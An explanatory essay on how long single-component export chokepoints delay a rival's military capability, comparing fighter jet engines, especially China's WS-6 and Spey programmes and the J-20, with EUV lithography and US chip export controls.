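# How long single-component chokepoints delay a rival's military capability: jet engines, chips and AI

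## What a hardware chokepoint is and how to measure the delay it causes

A hardware chokepoint is a product or process that very few suppliers offer and that has no ready substitute, so withholding it blocks whatever depends on it. A fighter aircraft cannot fly without its engine, and a factory cannot mass-produce the most advanced computer chips without one particular kind of machine. Governments sometimes stop their firms from selling such things to a rival, hoping that the rival's weapons will arrive later or perform worse. They have long done this with jet engines, and since 2019 the United States and its allies have based a good part of their China policy on withholding chipmaking equipment.

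Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used "chokepoint" for things that advanced chipmaking requires and that only the United States and its allies can supply. This definition identifies current chokepoints, but whether a part remains one depends on how hard it is to copy, which varies enormously. When Washington restricted exports of American chipmaking tools in October 2022, Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, judged that a Japanese firm and a Dutch one could produce substitutes within months. Nobody has yet produced a commercial substitute for the extreme ultraviolet machines made by ASML, another Dutch firm.

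Analysts usually gauge a chokepoint by market share, but Dallas warns in *Rethinking Export Controls* that this can mislead. A supplier with nearly the whole market has little leverage if the buyer can redesign the product or achieve the same military goal another way. Dallas calls such cases "mirage" chokepoints. Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), says the term has no clear definition and cites two Stanford engineers who use it interchangeably with "leading position". The two differ because customers prefer a firm in a leading position but could manage without it.

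### The fighter engine and the lithography machine

A turbofan is a jet engine in which a fan sends part of the incoming air around the engine's core. The rest enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it and a combustor burns fuel in it. The hot gas then spins a turbine, which drives the compressor and the fan, and leaves at the back as a jet. A fighter needs high thrust from a small, light engine, so its designers run the combustor and turbine (the "hot section") at extreme temperatures. For most of the jet age, only a few countries could design such engines, and the know-how required makes them unusually hard to copy. An air force also can't simply swap one model for another, because designers shape the aircraft around a particular engine's size, weight and airflow.

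A lithography machine prints circuits on a chip by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns fit more transistors in the same area. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of them, called immersion machines, focus it through a thin layer of water. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and its maker, ASML, relies on some 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chipmakers can make 7 nanometre (nm) chips with immersion DUV machines by printing a layer in several passes, known as multipatterning, but they need EUV machines to make the newer 5 nm generation in quantity.

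A jet engine goes directly into a weapon, while a lithography machine makes chips that go into computers, which people may then use to design a weapon or train an AI model. Each added step gives the rival another chance to get around the chokepoint, such as by importing the chips or renting the computers.

### Controls, licences and embargoes

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It usually requires the exporter to get a licence, which is a government's permission for a given sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses most "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department licenses munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Hot-section technology needs an American licence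 for every destination except Canada.

The effect of export controls therefore depends largely on how officials treat licence applications. Khan observed that American officers, deciding case by case, typically approved sales of controlled chipmaking equipment to China, so the controls had little effect. Under the rules of October 2022, officials would presume denial for advanced AI chips, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Officials can also reverse themselves quickly. Around the end of May 2025 the United States suspended sales of aircraft technology to COMAC, the Chinese state maker of airliners. In early July the Commerce Department let the engine maker GE Aerospace resume shipments to COMAC, according to Reuters' *US Lifts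 License Suspensions for GE Jet Engines to China's COMAC* (2025).

An embargo is a refusal to sell a whole class of goods to a particular country, often by several states together. The best-known example is CoCom, the Western committee that embargoed strategic technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Embargoes often restrict less than they appear to. The European Union declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, but each member decided for itself what it covered, according to SIPRI's *EU arms embargo on China*. Britain and France took it to mean lethal items and major weapon platforms. Britain went on to export a Searchwater radar to China, and France exported Dauphin helicopters.

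The date of an embargo does not by itself show that a state went without the part. American regulations call this problem "foreign availability", which exists when a non-American source can supply a product of comparable quality in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective.

### How the idea entered US chip policy

Political scientists were already using the term "chokepoint". *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) described a "chokepoint effect", in which a state that controls a global network can shut its adversaries out. Khan and Flynn, two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, did the most to apply the idea to chip factories. Their 2020 paper, *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, began with how concentrated the industry was. They counted 94 chipmakers that had,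 or planned, the capacity to make chips at 180 nm or below, but only three at 5 nm. Equipment accounted for up to 80 percent of the cost of a factory. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the equipment market, while China made about 2 percent. If those three countries stopped selling, Khan and Flynn argued, China would find it nearly impossible to build or keep advanced factories "for the foreseeable future". China would then keep importing chips, which the democracies could sell for civilian purposes and refuse to its military and security services.

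The argument spread quickly, partly through people who took government jobs. Baums counts 14 uses of "choke points" in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. Khan became a director at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and later an adviser to the commerce secretary, according to his IFP profile, *Saif Khan*. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, both former senior fellows at CSET, also held technology posts at the Council, according to ITIF's *Tarun Chhabra* and CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

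On 16 September 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the change of aim. The United States had followed a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The October rules followed three weeks later and went beyond Khan and Flynn's proposal by also cutting off China's civilian buyers from the best AI chips.

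The new aim, a lead "as large as possible", is harder to assess than the old aim of keeping a rival two generations behind, because it sets no fixed target. The only way to judge the policy is to estimate how much later the rival reaches a given capability than it would have without the policy.

### Five dates that can each mean "catching up"

There are at least five moments at which an observer might declare a chokepoint over:

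- The first working prototype, when the part runs on a test stand or in a laboratory.
- The first use in service, when an air force or a factory relies on it in ordinary operation.
- Volume production, when the makers turn out as many as the users need, at a tolerable cost and failure rate.
- The end of imports, when the state stops buying the foreign part.
- Equality with the best foreign product, which is a moving target, since the leaders go on improving theirs.

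Years can separate one development milestone from the next, even for the firm that reaches them first. ASML shipped EUV demonstration tools between 2006 and 2008 and a fuller prototype in 2010. Chipmakers began commercial production with its EUV machines in 2019 and used them for 5 nm chips in 2020. The date of ASML's success therefore differs by 14 years depending on whether success means the first demonstration tool or 5 nm production.

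Estimates of China's lag in chipmaking vary in the same way. Khan and Flynn placed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, "half a decade" behind the state of the art when it had just begun to make small numbers of 14 nm chips. Nine months later, Khan put the gap at six years, comparing SMIC's 14 nm output with the 5 nm chips that the leaders were by then producing. CSIS put it at eight years, because Intel mass-produced 14 nm chips in 2014 and SMIC, by its reckoning, did so only in 2022. All three figures are defensible, but a reader who compared the first with the last might wrongly conclude that China had fallen three years further behind.

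Some projects never reach the later milestones. SMEE, a Chinese lithography firm founded in 2002, built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has made no commercial sales of it since, according to the AI Futures Project. Another Chinese firm has started on immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, compared with 130 from ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China has also built an EUV prototype, but it has produced no chips, and the country is nowhere near having an EUV machine it can use.

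The dates can also come in different orders. If the seller stops selling, imports may end well before the domestic part is ready. Or a state may produce in volume while still depending on foreign inputs. For example, a Chinese EUV machine that relied on Japanese photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, would be exposed to a Japanese export ban.

Vague descriptions of a technology's stage of development make both forecasts and histories unreliable. The AI Futures Project notes that "pre-commercial" applied to ASML's EUV tools from 2006 to 2019. It also notes that one prototype might satisfy a forecasting question about a "fully functional" Chinese machine many years before China has machines fit for mass production.

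### Component delay and capability delay

Even with the date fixed, the measured delay depends on whether one is timing the part or the weapon. Component delay is the number of extra years a state takes to make the withheld part itself. Capability delay is the number of extra years it takes to field the weapon or system that needs the part, by whatever route. Each is the year the event happened under denial minus the year it would have happened had the supplier been willing to sell.

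A hypothetical country begins a fighter programme in year 0 and asks a foreign firm for the engine. If the firm agrees, the fighter enters service in year 10 with purchased engines. The country learns to make the engine from the firm's drawings, and its own version enters service in year 15. If the firm refuses, the country must develop an engine alone, which takes until year 40. Meanwhile, it buys a somewhat different engine from a second foreign seller, redesigns the rear of the aircraft to fit, and has the fighter in service in year 13.

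| Milestone (invented figures) | Open supply | Supplier refuses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made engine: first working prototype | Year 9 | Year 22 | 13 years |
| Home-made engine: first use in service | Year 15 | Year 40 | 25 years |
| Home-made engine: volume production | Year 18 | Year 44 | 26 years |
| Home-made engine: end of imports | Year 20 | Year 50 | 30 years |
| Home-made engine: equality with the best foreign engine | Year 35 | Year 65 | 30 years |
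| Fighter: first use in service | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 years |

Measured by first use in service, the refusal delayed the country's engine by 25 years and the aircraft by three. The embargo could be called a great success if judged by the engine, but it would have made little difference to a neighbouring air force. The country took 40 years to make its engine, but only 25 of those years count as delay because the work would have taken 15 years without the embargo.

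Small changes to this example greatly change the capability delay. Without the second seller, the fighter would have been delayed 30 years, until the home-made engine was ready in year 40. That is longer than the delay to the engine itself. If the second seller supplied engines for only 100 of the 300 fighters the country wanted, the first squadron would still be three years late, but the full fleet might be decades late. The substitute engine could also be weaker, so that the country got its fighter on time but with less capability than planned. A capability delay should therefore be measured for a stated quantity and quality.

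The main difficulty is the "open supply" column. Its values are given in the invented case, but nobody observes them in history, because the supplier either sold or did not. Every claim about how long a chokepoint held therefore contains a guess, often unstated, about what would have happened otherwise.

Estimates of delay often wrongly assume that the rival would otherwise have made the part promptly. Khan and Flynn expected China to struggle even under favourable conditions, and saw little chance of a fully home-grown equipment industry in the foreseeable future, with or without controls. EUV took 23 years to get from the founding of the American research consortium in 1997 to 5 nm production in 2020, even though the world's best suppliers were willing to help ASML. A Chinese effort that began in earnest in 2015 or 2021 would probably not have finished by 2026 under any policy. The Dutch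 refusal to license an EUV sale in 2019 may therefore have caused little component delay so far. But it stopped Chinese factories from buying the machines, so it began delaying their most advanced chips at once. Unlike in the fighter example, the refusal has so far delayed the products that depend on the part much more than the part itself.

Open supply can discourage home production, because buyers have little reason to choose an inferior domestic part when they can buy the best foreign one. Baums argues that this held back China's chip industry before 2022. The state spent heavily, but Chinese firms preferred better and cheaper imports until the controls gave domestic suppliers the customers they had lacked. If that is right, denial could bring the home-made part forward, making the component delay negative even while the capability delay was positive. Rasser and Wolf accept that the controls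 strengthen Beijing's motive to make its own chips, but doubt that motive is enough, given China's shortages of components, skills and know-how and its failure to meet the targets it set in 2015.

Khan and Flynn estimated the effect of equipment controls in market share rather than years. They found that controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent after adjusting for quality. But they compared China's share under controls with its current share, even though they said that share was rising and would keep rising if exports continued. If their premises are right, a comparison with China's projected share without controls would have shown a larger effect.

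We cannot observe how long a country would have taken without a chokepoint, so the best available substitute is to compare cases. China's decades of work on fighter engines are the best-documented case. Other countries' engine programs, some with willing foreign partners and some without, help show how much of the delay China would have faced anyway. The Cold War embargoes and the chip controls in force since 2019 extend the comparison beyond engines, and published forecasts give estimated dates for overcoming the chokepoints that remain.

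## Why engines and other complex parts are hard to copy

Chinese engineers have had foreign fighter engines to take apart for decades, and the physics of jet engines is in any university library, but they still took decades to build a comparable engine. Most of the difficulty lies in the hot section, especially the high-pressure turbine, the ring of blades directly behind the combustor.

### Inside the hot section

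To get more thrust, designers have raised the temperature of the gas entering the turbine above the melting point of the blades. Nickel, the main ingredient of the blades, melts at 1,455°C, while the aviation reference site PlaneFYI gives a working temperature above 1,500°C. The metal has to stay well below that, but parts inside a gas turbine still withstand more than 1,200 kelvin (about 930°C), according to the University of Cambridge's *Grown, Not Forged*.

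The blade must also withstand the force of its own spinning. *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"*, a blog post by aakash, conveys the scale, though it gives no sources for its figures. The blade turns faster than a Formula One engine at its limit of 15,000 revolutions a minute, and the outward pull on it exceeds the weight of a small car. An airliner's blade has to bear this for some 30,000 hours, more than three years of continuous running. A fighter's engine runs for far fewer hours, but its pilot changes the throttle often, and each change heats or cools the metal again.

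The blade stays solid largely because air cools it. The engine sends some air from the compressor through narrow passages inside each blade. The air takes heat from the metal, leaves through small holes and spreads over the surface as a thin film between the metal and the hot gas. To form the passages, the foundry places a ceramic core in the mould, casts the metal around it and then dissolves the core. If the core shifts slightly, one wall comes out too thin. Diverting air for cooling reduces thrust, so a maker with poorer passages gets a weaker engine whether it diverts more air or runs the engine cooler.

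Makers coat the outside of the blade with a layer of ceramic a fraction of a millimetre thick, which conducts heat poorly. Ceramic and metal expand by different amounts as they warm, so a metallic layer between them holds the ceramic on. This layer also keeps oxygen away from the alloy. Where the ceramic flakes off, the metal underneath overheats and the blade fails early.

The alloy also took a long time to develop. Hot metal under load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. According to aakash, the alloy in Frank Whittle's first British jet engines crept above 700°C and lasted only tens of hours. Metallurgists then found that adding more titanium and some aluminium made it much stronger. Later generations added rhenium, of which the world produces about fifty tonnes a year. Doubling the rhenium made the alloy brittle, so the latest generation adds ruthenium, which is rarer still.

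Ordinary cast metal is a mass of small crystals, and hot blades tend to crack along the boundaries between them. In Advanced Materials & Processes (2025), the casting firm Howmet Aerospace describes how foundries line up the boundaries with the length of the blade, so that the outward pull as the blade spins does not open them, or remove the boundaries by growing the blade as a single crystal. Lee Langston, a mechanical engineer, says single-crystal blades last longer, resist corrosion better, can have thinner walls and melt at a higher temperature. The F-22, the American stealth fighter, uses such blades in its engines, according to Machine Design's *Single crystal turbine blades earn ASME milestone status* (2018).

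The foundry grows a single-crystal blade by pouring the alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly drawing the mould out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow corkscrew passage at that end lets only one crystal through. The withdrawal takes about ten hours, and the temperature drops by about a thousand degrees over five or six inches, according to the lecture notes *Single-crystal turbine blade growth in gradient furnaces*. A $3 million furnace makes 16 to 32 blades a day, at about $6,000 each.

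Any disturbance, impurity or trapped gas can start a stray crystal, and inspectors then scrap the blade. aakash puts the casting yield (the share of blades that pass) at 50 to 70 percent for established makers and in the low tens for a newcomer's first years. Other estimates for established makers approach 90 percent. A determined government could scrap four blades out of five and still equip its fighters, so poor yield alone would not stop it.

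Blades that pass inspection and fail later are a worse problem, because their defects show up only when the blades are run. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, described the usual remedy in a passage that akkartik (2008) quotes. Engineers test materials in rigs until they know their limits, then test single components, and assemble a whole engine only at the end, when they can trace a failure to its cause. This takes even leading manufacturers a long time. GE ran its GE9X airliner engine for 5,000 hours and 8,000 simulated flights, even though it derived from an earlier engine. A foundry that changes one ingredient or cooling step may need months to learn whether the change helped.

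### What a finished blade does not reveal

Engineers who hold a foreign blade can measure its composition and map its passages. But they cannot tell from it how fast the foundry withdrew the mould, what its staff adjusted when yields fell, or which trace element prevents cracks that appear only after a thousand hours. Engine makers also cast blades differently from one another. *Single-crystal turbine blade growth in gradient furnaces* reports that GE and Pratt & Whitney grow 16 to 24 blades on one cluster, while Rolls-Royce grows four. Copiers also see only the blades that passed inspection, although they would learn more from the rejected ones.

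Much of the missing information is tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced people find hard to write down. Even a country that once had this knowledge can lose it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives the example of Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When the United States tried to make it again, few records of the process remained, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, concluded that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

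Stolen drawings are only of limited use for the same reason. Mauro Gilli told the magazine *The Diplomat* that they may be out of date, omit how the parts fit together, or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. Impurities in a casting, or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld, can cause a catastrophic failure. The copier may also lack the tools. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. China's own engines for its copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

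Tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever. *Comment on "Learning to Build the Bomb"* (Ahmad Shariati, 2008) gives the example of workers needing to wear fabric gloves when they assemble centrifuges, which was a trick of the trade until somebody published it. Some of the know-how behind any chokepoint will leak through articles, patents and former employees, although no one can predict which parts.

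### The argument that copying has become harder

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who work on military technology at the NATO Defense College and ETH Zurich, have built these observations into a general theory. They argue that copying saves a latecomer time and money only if it can easily acquire the laboratories, factories and skilled people needed to use a foreign design (its "absorptive capacity"), and only if the leader's know-how leaks out before the weapon is obsolete. In their view, rising complexity has undermined both conditions. They were arguing against what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness, the idea that latecomers benefit by copying what the leaders paid to discover.

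A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. During the First World War, a car maker could move into aircraft engines, and Rolls-Royce had an excellent one within about a year of starting. Today a car factory doesn't need stealth shaping or machine tools as precise as those that make fighter engines, so a strong civilian industry helps less. The knowledge is also spread among thousands of people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, but more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35, so a single defector could bring only a fraction of what they know.

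The Gillis tested this on two rising powers. The German case concerns HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, whose turbines and uniform battery of big guns made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany was badly placed to copy it, because it had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, resisted costlier ships and obstructed research on turbines. Yet Germany matched the ship within three to five years, and its armour, shells and gunnery instruments were in some respects better. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones.

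China, by contrast, had many advantages when it set out to match the F-22 in the late 1990s. It had a booming economy, Western joint ventures, a Russian licence to build the Su-27, and access to an F-117 shot down over Serbia. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs. It spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 entered service in 2017, but radar could pick up the shapes at its sides and rear, and its engines were weaker than planned. It took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22 did. The Gillis estimate that the J-20 cost only 14 to 20 percent less than the F-22, although the unit prices they cite ($100–120 million against $143 million) imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

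The comparison is clever because the theory predicts the opposite of what the two countries' circumstances would suggest. But two cases cannot separate the effect of complexity from other differences between the countries. Germany in 1906 lacked experience with battleships, but it had some of the world's best steelmakers and chemists, and the Gillis themselves credit the arms maker Krupp's steel and the chemical industry for much of the success. China in the 1990s was a poor country whose aircraft industry knew only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. These differences must explain some of the gap in speed. A 2017 US Air Force study is stronger evidence because it holds the country constant. It estimated that just restarting production of the F-22, six years after the line closed, would cost $10 billion.

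### Objections and replies

Robert Farley, a political scientist, wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that the Gillis' article could upend scholarly thinking about how military technology spreads. Michael Horowitz, whose earlier work the Gillis had criticised, had warned that military technology might become "lootable" as it drew closer to commercial products. The Gillis answered that an advanced weapon needs specialised design and manufacturing skills that commercial firms lack, even when many of its parts are for sale. Horowitz and Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal *International Security*, and the Gillis replied. The main question is how much a modern weapon depends on its parts and how much on fitting them together. The "lootable" view is most plausible for small drones and software, and least plausible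 for fighter engines.

Mauro Gilli told Gady that some production skills come only with long experience, however much a government wants them. Andrea Gilli said that engineers and managers in defence companies mostly agreed, but other political scientists told the Gillis that a determined government would find a way.

Farley objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, that being second may be worth little, because a few loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible on radar. They also noted that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the theory behind it in 1962, and the F-117 entered service in the 1980s, yet by 2019 no other country had a fighter equal to the F-22. Their reply works only if the opponent is the United States, because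 an imperfect stealth aircraft could still be a large advantage against a neighbour flying older fighters.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) expresses doubt that technology gaps created by export controls last long. It cites Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop rival industries from growing in the United States and continental Europe. The Gillis would expect that outcome for a loom, which a skilled mechanic could understand by looking at it, so the example is weak evidence of how long export controls would delay a rival's jet engines.

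### How the argument has fared since 2019

When the Gillis wrote, the engine intended for the J-20 had exploded on a test stand and, according to one anonymous source, Chinese engineers could not find out why. They quoted specialists who saw little prospect of China narrowing the engine gap soon. At the 2022 Zhuhai air show, China displayed two J-20s that state media described as the first with Chinese-made engines, The Washington Times (2022) reported. The intended engine entered production in 2023, according to aakash. National Security Journal's *China's J-20* reports that China now fields many J-20s, though their stealth trails that of the best Western jets.

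The specialists were too pessimistic about engines. The Gillis were closer to right about time, since China saved no time on the aircraft and needed even longer for its intended engine. It is harder to judge whether China has caught up in quality. Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist in Chinese military aircraft, told Hush-Kit's *Everything you always wanted to know about Chinese air power* (2021) that the J-20 did not come close to the F-22, especially with its interim engines. China claims that its new engine has more thrust than the F-22's, but it publishes no service record that outsiders could check.

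The Gillis chose the most demanding test of success, equality with the best foreign product. They wrote little about quantity, but China went on to build a large fleet of somewhat inferior stealth fighters. Copying also doesn't always produce something inferior. The National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* judged that two Chinese fighters, one developed with Israeli help and the other based on the Su-27, were roughly equal to those in advanced air forces.

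Submarines fit the theory less well. They are as complex as fighters, but CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* reports that China quietened its nuclear submarines in about half the time the United States and the Soviet Union needed, and suggests that espionage helped. If so, stolen information can save considerable time even on a very complex system.

### Comparing the turbofan with the EUV machine

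The engineering and the cases suggest that a chokepoint lasts longer if the know-how is tacit, each test takes months, the part depends on many specialist suppliers, and users cannot tolerate failures. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest chip patterns, has most of these features but not to the same degree. It fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, to make a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors.

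| Feature | Fighter turbofan | EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | High: casting, alloys, how parts age | High: light source, mirrors, alignment |
| Length of a test | Months or more, because wear appears slowly | Days for a printed pattern, longer for wear |
| Specialist suppliers | About 100 firms behind a single blade | Some 5,100 suppliers to ASML |
| Result of a fault | Can destroy the aircraft | Scrapped chips or an idle machine |
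| Examples a rival can study | Many; China has bought and taken apart foreign engines | None sold to China |
| Willing sellers | Several makers, including Russian ones | ASML only |
| Units needed | At least one for every aircraft, plus spares | A few machines can supply a factory |

Supplier networks lengthen both chokepoints, because a rival has to reproduce the product's suppliers as well as the product itself. aakash counts only seven companies able to cast turbine blades at scale, all with their main plants in the United States or Britain. That count must be leaving out the foundries that supply Russia's and China's own engines, so it shows how few Western suppliers there are, not how rare the skill is. ASML's suppliers are harder to bypass because no other complete supplier network for EUV exists.

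The two products differ most in the consequences of a defect. A chip factory tests its chips before selling them and discards the faulty ones. If only a third work, each good chip costs about three times as much to make, which a government can decide to pay. An engine maker can also scrap a bad casting, but it cannot identify in advance the blades that will crack after 200 hours. The Gillis point out that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. A country can therefore start using a poor lithography machine much sooner than a poor engine. An air force can make do with unreliable engines by overhauling them constantly or fitting two to each aircraft, but its aircraft then fly fewer hours.

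By itself, this would make the EUV machine the weaker chokepoint. Three other rows of the table suggest the opposite, since China has no EUV machine to dismantle, no second seller to buy from and no comparable network of suppliers. But a copier would need fewer EUV machines than engines. Ten good EUV machines would matter a great deal to a chip industry, while ten good engines would equip five J-20s. It is hard to say which of these factors matters most.

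The Gillis explain why copying a stealth fighter should take longer than copying a battleship, but they give no formula for converting components or lines of code into years. How long a rival takes also depends on its starting point, its spending and the number of engineers it can spare. Their theory also can't show how much of that time a supplier's refusal added, because a very hard part can take decades to develop even with open supply, as EUV did.

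If people pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working side by side, then refusing to train a rival's engineers should delay the rival more than refusing to sell it finished engines, which it can take apart but not fully understand. Licensed production, in which the owner supplies drawings, tools and often instructors, should therefore be the most valuable thing to deny. Yet China's copy of the Su-27 had years of engine trouble, even though China had a licence for the fighter and help from Russian instructors.

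## China's fighter engine programmes to 2026

According to *Powering Proliferation*, a CSIS brief by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, China's licence for the Su-27 covered the airframe and its assembly lines, and Chinese engineers began copying the engine on their own. The Rolls-Royce Spey is a better test of how much know-how a willing owner can pass on. In 1975 Rolls-Royce sold China the right to build this fighter engine, along with machine tools, documents and training, but Chinese factories still needed about 30 years to produce it in quantity.

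China calls its version of the Spey the WS-9, where WS stands for *woshan*, Chinese for turbofan. Engineers in the north-eastern city of Shenyang began the WS-6 in 1964, and the government cancelled it 20 years later. The WS-10 now powers most of China's modern fighter types. The WS-15 is the intended engine of the J-20 stealth fighter, but as of December 2026 outsiders still cannot tell how many J-20s have it.

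The industry behind these engines developed from a weak base. In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China blueprints and factories for turbojets, a simpler kind of jet engine without a fan, and trained Chinese engineers. The training stopped when the two governments fell out in 1960. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, argue that China then had too few experienced people to absorb what it had received. The government also spent only 150 million yuan over 20 years on its main fighter's turbojet, about 5 percent of the cost of a comparable Western programme.

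### The WS-6

In May 1964 China's air force asked for a fighter better than the J-7, its copy of the Soviet MiG-21. Designers proposed the J-8, with improved turbojets, and the more ambitious J-9, with a new turbofan, the WS-6. The WS-6's history comes mainly from unsigned Chinese accounts, which F-2, a contributor to the Secret Projects forum, posted in translation. Some of the dates they give differ by about a year.

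The engineers drew on the turbine and combustor of the civil Spey, the compressors of Chinese turbojets and features of an American engine, the J79. Their first engine ran in June 1968. It was hard to start and vibrated badly, its turbine ran too hot, and its compressor surged (the airflow through it broke down). According to the Chinese accounts, the cause was a lack of earlier research on components. The team had to run the whole engine to find the faults in each part, the reverse of the order Feynman described.

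Political decisions caused more delay. Officials stopped the WS-6 in February 1971 to free people for a transport version and restarted it that September. They stopped it again in April 1972 so that the industry could concentrate on the Spey, and restarted it in December 1976. Between 1967 and 1974 the work moved from Shenyang to Zhuzhou in the south, back to Shenyang, on to Jiangyou in Sichuan, and back to Shenyang. For a time the air force also wanted the J-9 to reach Mach 3 and 30,000 metres, which neither Chinese nor Soviet engineers could achieve.

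The WS-6 nevertheless reached its design performance in October 1980. In February 1982 an improved version, the WS-6G, met its target of about 31,000 pounds of thrust on the ground. By then the government was cutting military spending. It cancelled the J-9 and the attack aircraft that would have used the engine, halted the WS-6 in July 1983 and ended the programme early in 1984.

The prototype's 31,000 pounds of thrust matched what the makers of the WS-10 advertised a quarter of a century later, so a prototype's thrust is a poor guide to how close a country is to a usable engine. The team had built about ten engines by 1983 and tested complete engines for a total of 334 hours. Nobody knows how long the turbine blades would have lasted in a fighter. Some Chinese writers think that persistence would have brought success, as it did with missile defence. The counterargument in one translated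 account is that a rocket engine burns once, whereas an aircraft engine must survive repeated heating and cooling.

The Chinese government's own decision, rather than a foreign supplier's refusal, ended the WS-6. If the government had continued the programme, China might have had a domestic turbofan in service by the late 1980s, or it might have spent another decade working on the engine's blades.

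### The Spey, or WS-9

At the end of 1971 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, complained about the quality of the country's engines and asked how an aircraft could fight with a bad heart. Chinese officials approached Britain the following May, and the two sides signed the Spey deal on 13 December 1975. (Holderness and colleagues date the sale to 1976, when trial production began.) Rolls-Royce had developed this version of the Spey in the 1960s for Britain's Phantom fighters. It was no longer new, but was a generation ahead of anything China could make.

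The Xi'an Aero-Engine Company, which was to build the engine, received lathes, milling machines, broaching machines (which cut shaped slots in metal) and test equipment. It sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses, and its staff translated and copied 420,000 pages of documents. By late 1979 they had assembled four engines, one of which ran for 150 hours in a joint British-Chinese endurance test. Early in 1980 the engine passed further tests in England, including starts at −40°C, giving China a qualified fighter turbofan four years after the contract.

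Production then stopped because the engines had no customer. China had bought the engine before designing an aircraft to use it. In April 1982 The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (5)* described the engines as expensive failures. The air force would not buy them because they were too small for bombers and too large for fighters, and officials were trying to persuade the navy to put them in patrol boats.

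China had also misjudged what it needed to learn. It ordered only ten engines, four to be built from parts made in Xi'an and six from British kits, and planned to take samples apart and copy them. Rolls-Royce's advisers warned that a factory masters an engine by building it in series. The Xi'an managers kept these advisers out of the production area, and Chinese engineers visited them in their hotels to ask questions. In 1980 China proposed a joint project to improve the Spey. Rolls-Royce declined because it saw no market for an upgraded obsolete engine.

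Britain's narrow reading of the 1989 arms embargo let Spey exports continue. In 1996 the Xi'an company and Rolls-Royce opened a joint factory to make turbine blades and vanes for civil engines. In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China 90 reconditioned Speys for the JH-7, a strike aircraft, and reportedly agreed again to let China build the engine. China certified its version, the WS-9, in 2003.

Sources differ on when full home production began. Cheung and colleagues, using Chinese military newspapers from 2008 and 2010, put serial production in the late 2000s. Holderness and colleagues write that the line produced home-grown engines only in 2013, but also that the project took 30 years instead of the expected ten. Counted from 1976, 30 years ends in 2006, seven years before their 2013 date. The evidence best supports the late 2000s for volume production. The 2013 date may mark the end of reliance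 on Rolls-Royce's tooling and support.

The Spey is the strongest evidence that turbofan know-how is hard to transfer, since Rolls-Royce was trying to teach it. But it does not prove that learning it takes 30 years, because for much of that time hardly anyone in China was making Speys. The air force did not want them, the factory had finished its tiny order, and the government was cutting military budgets. Once China had an aircraft that needed the engine and a closer relationship with Rolls-Royce, certification followed within a few years. A determined buyer with a large order might have taken much closer to the expected ten years.

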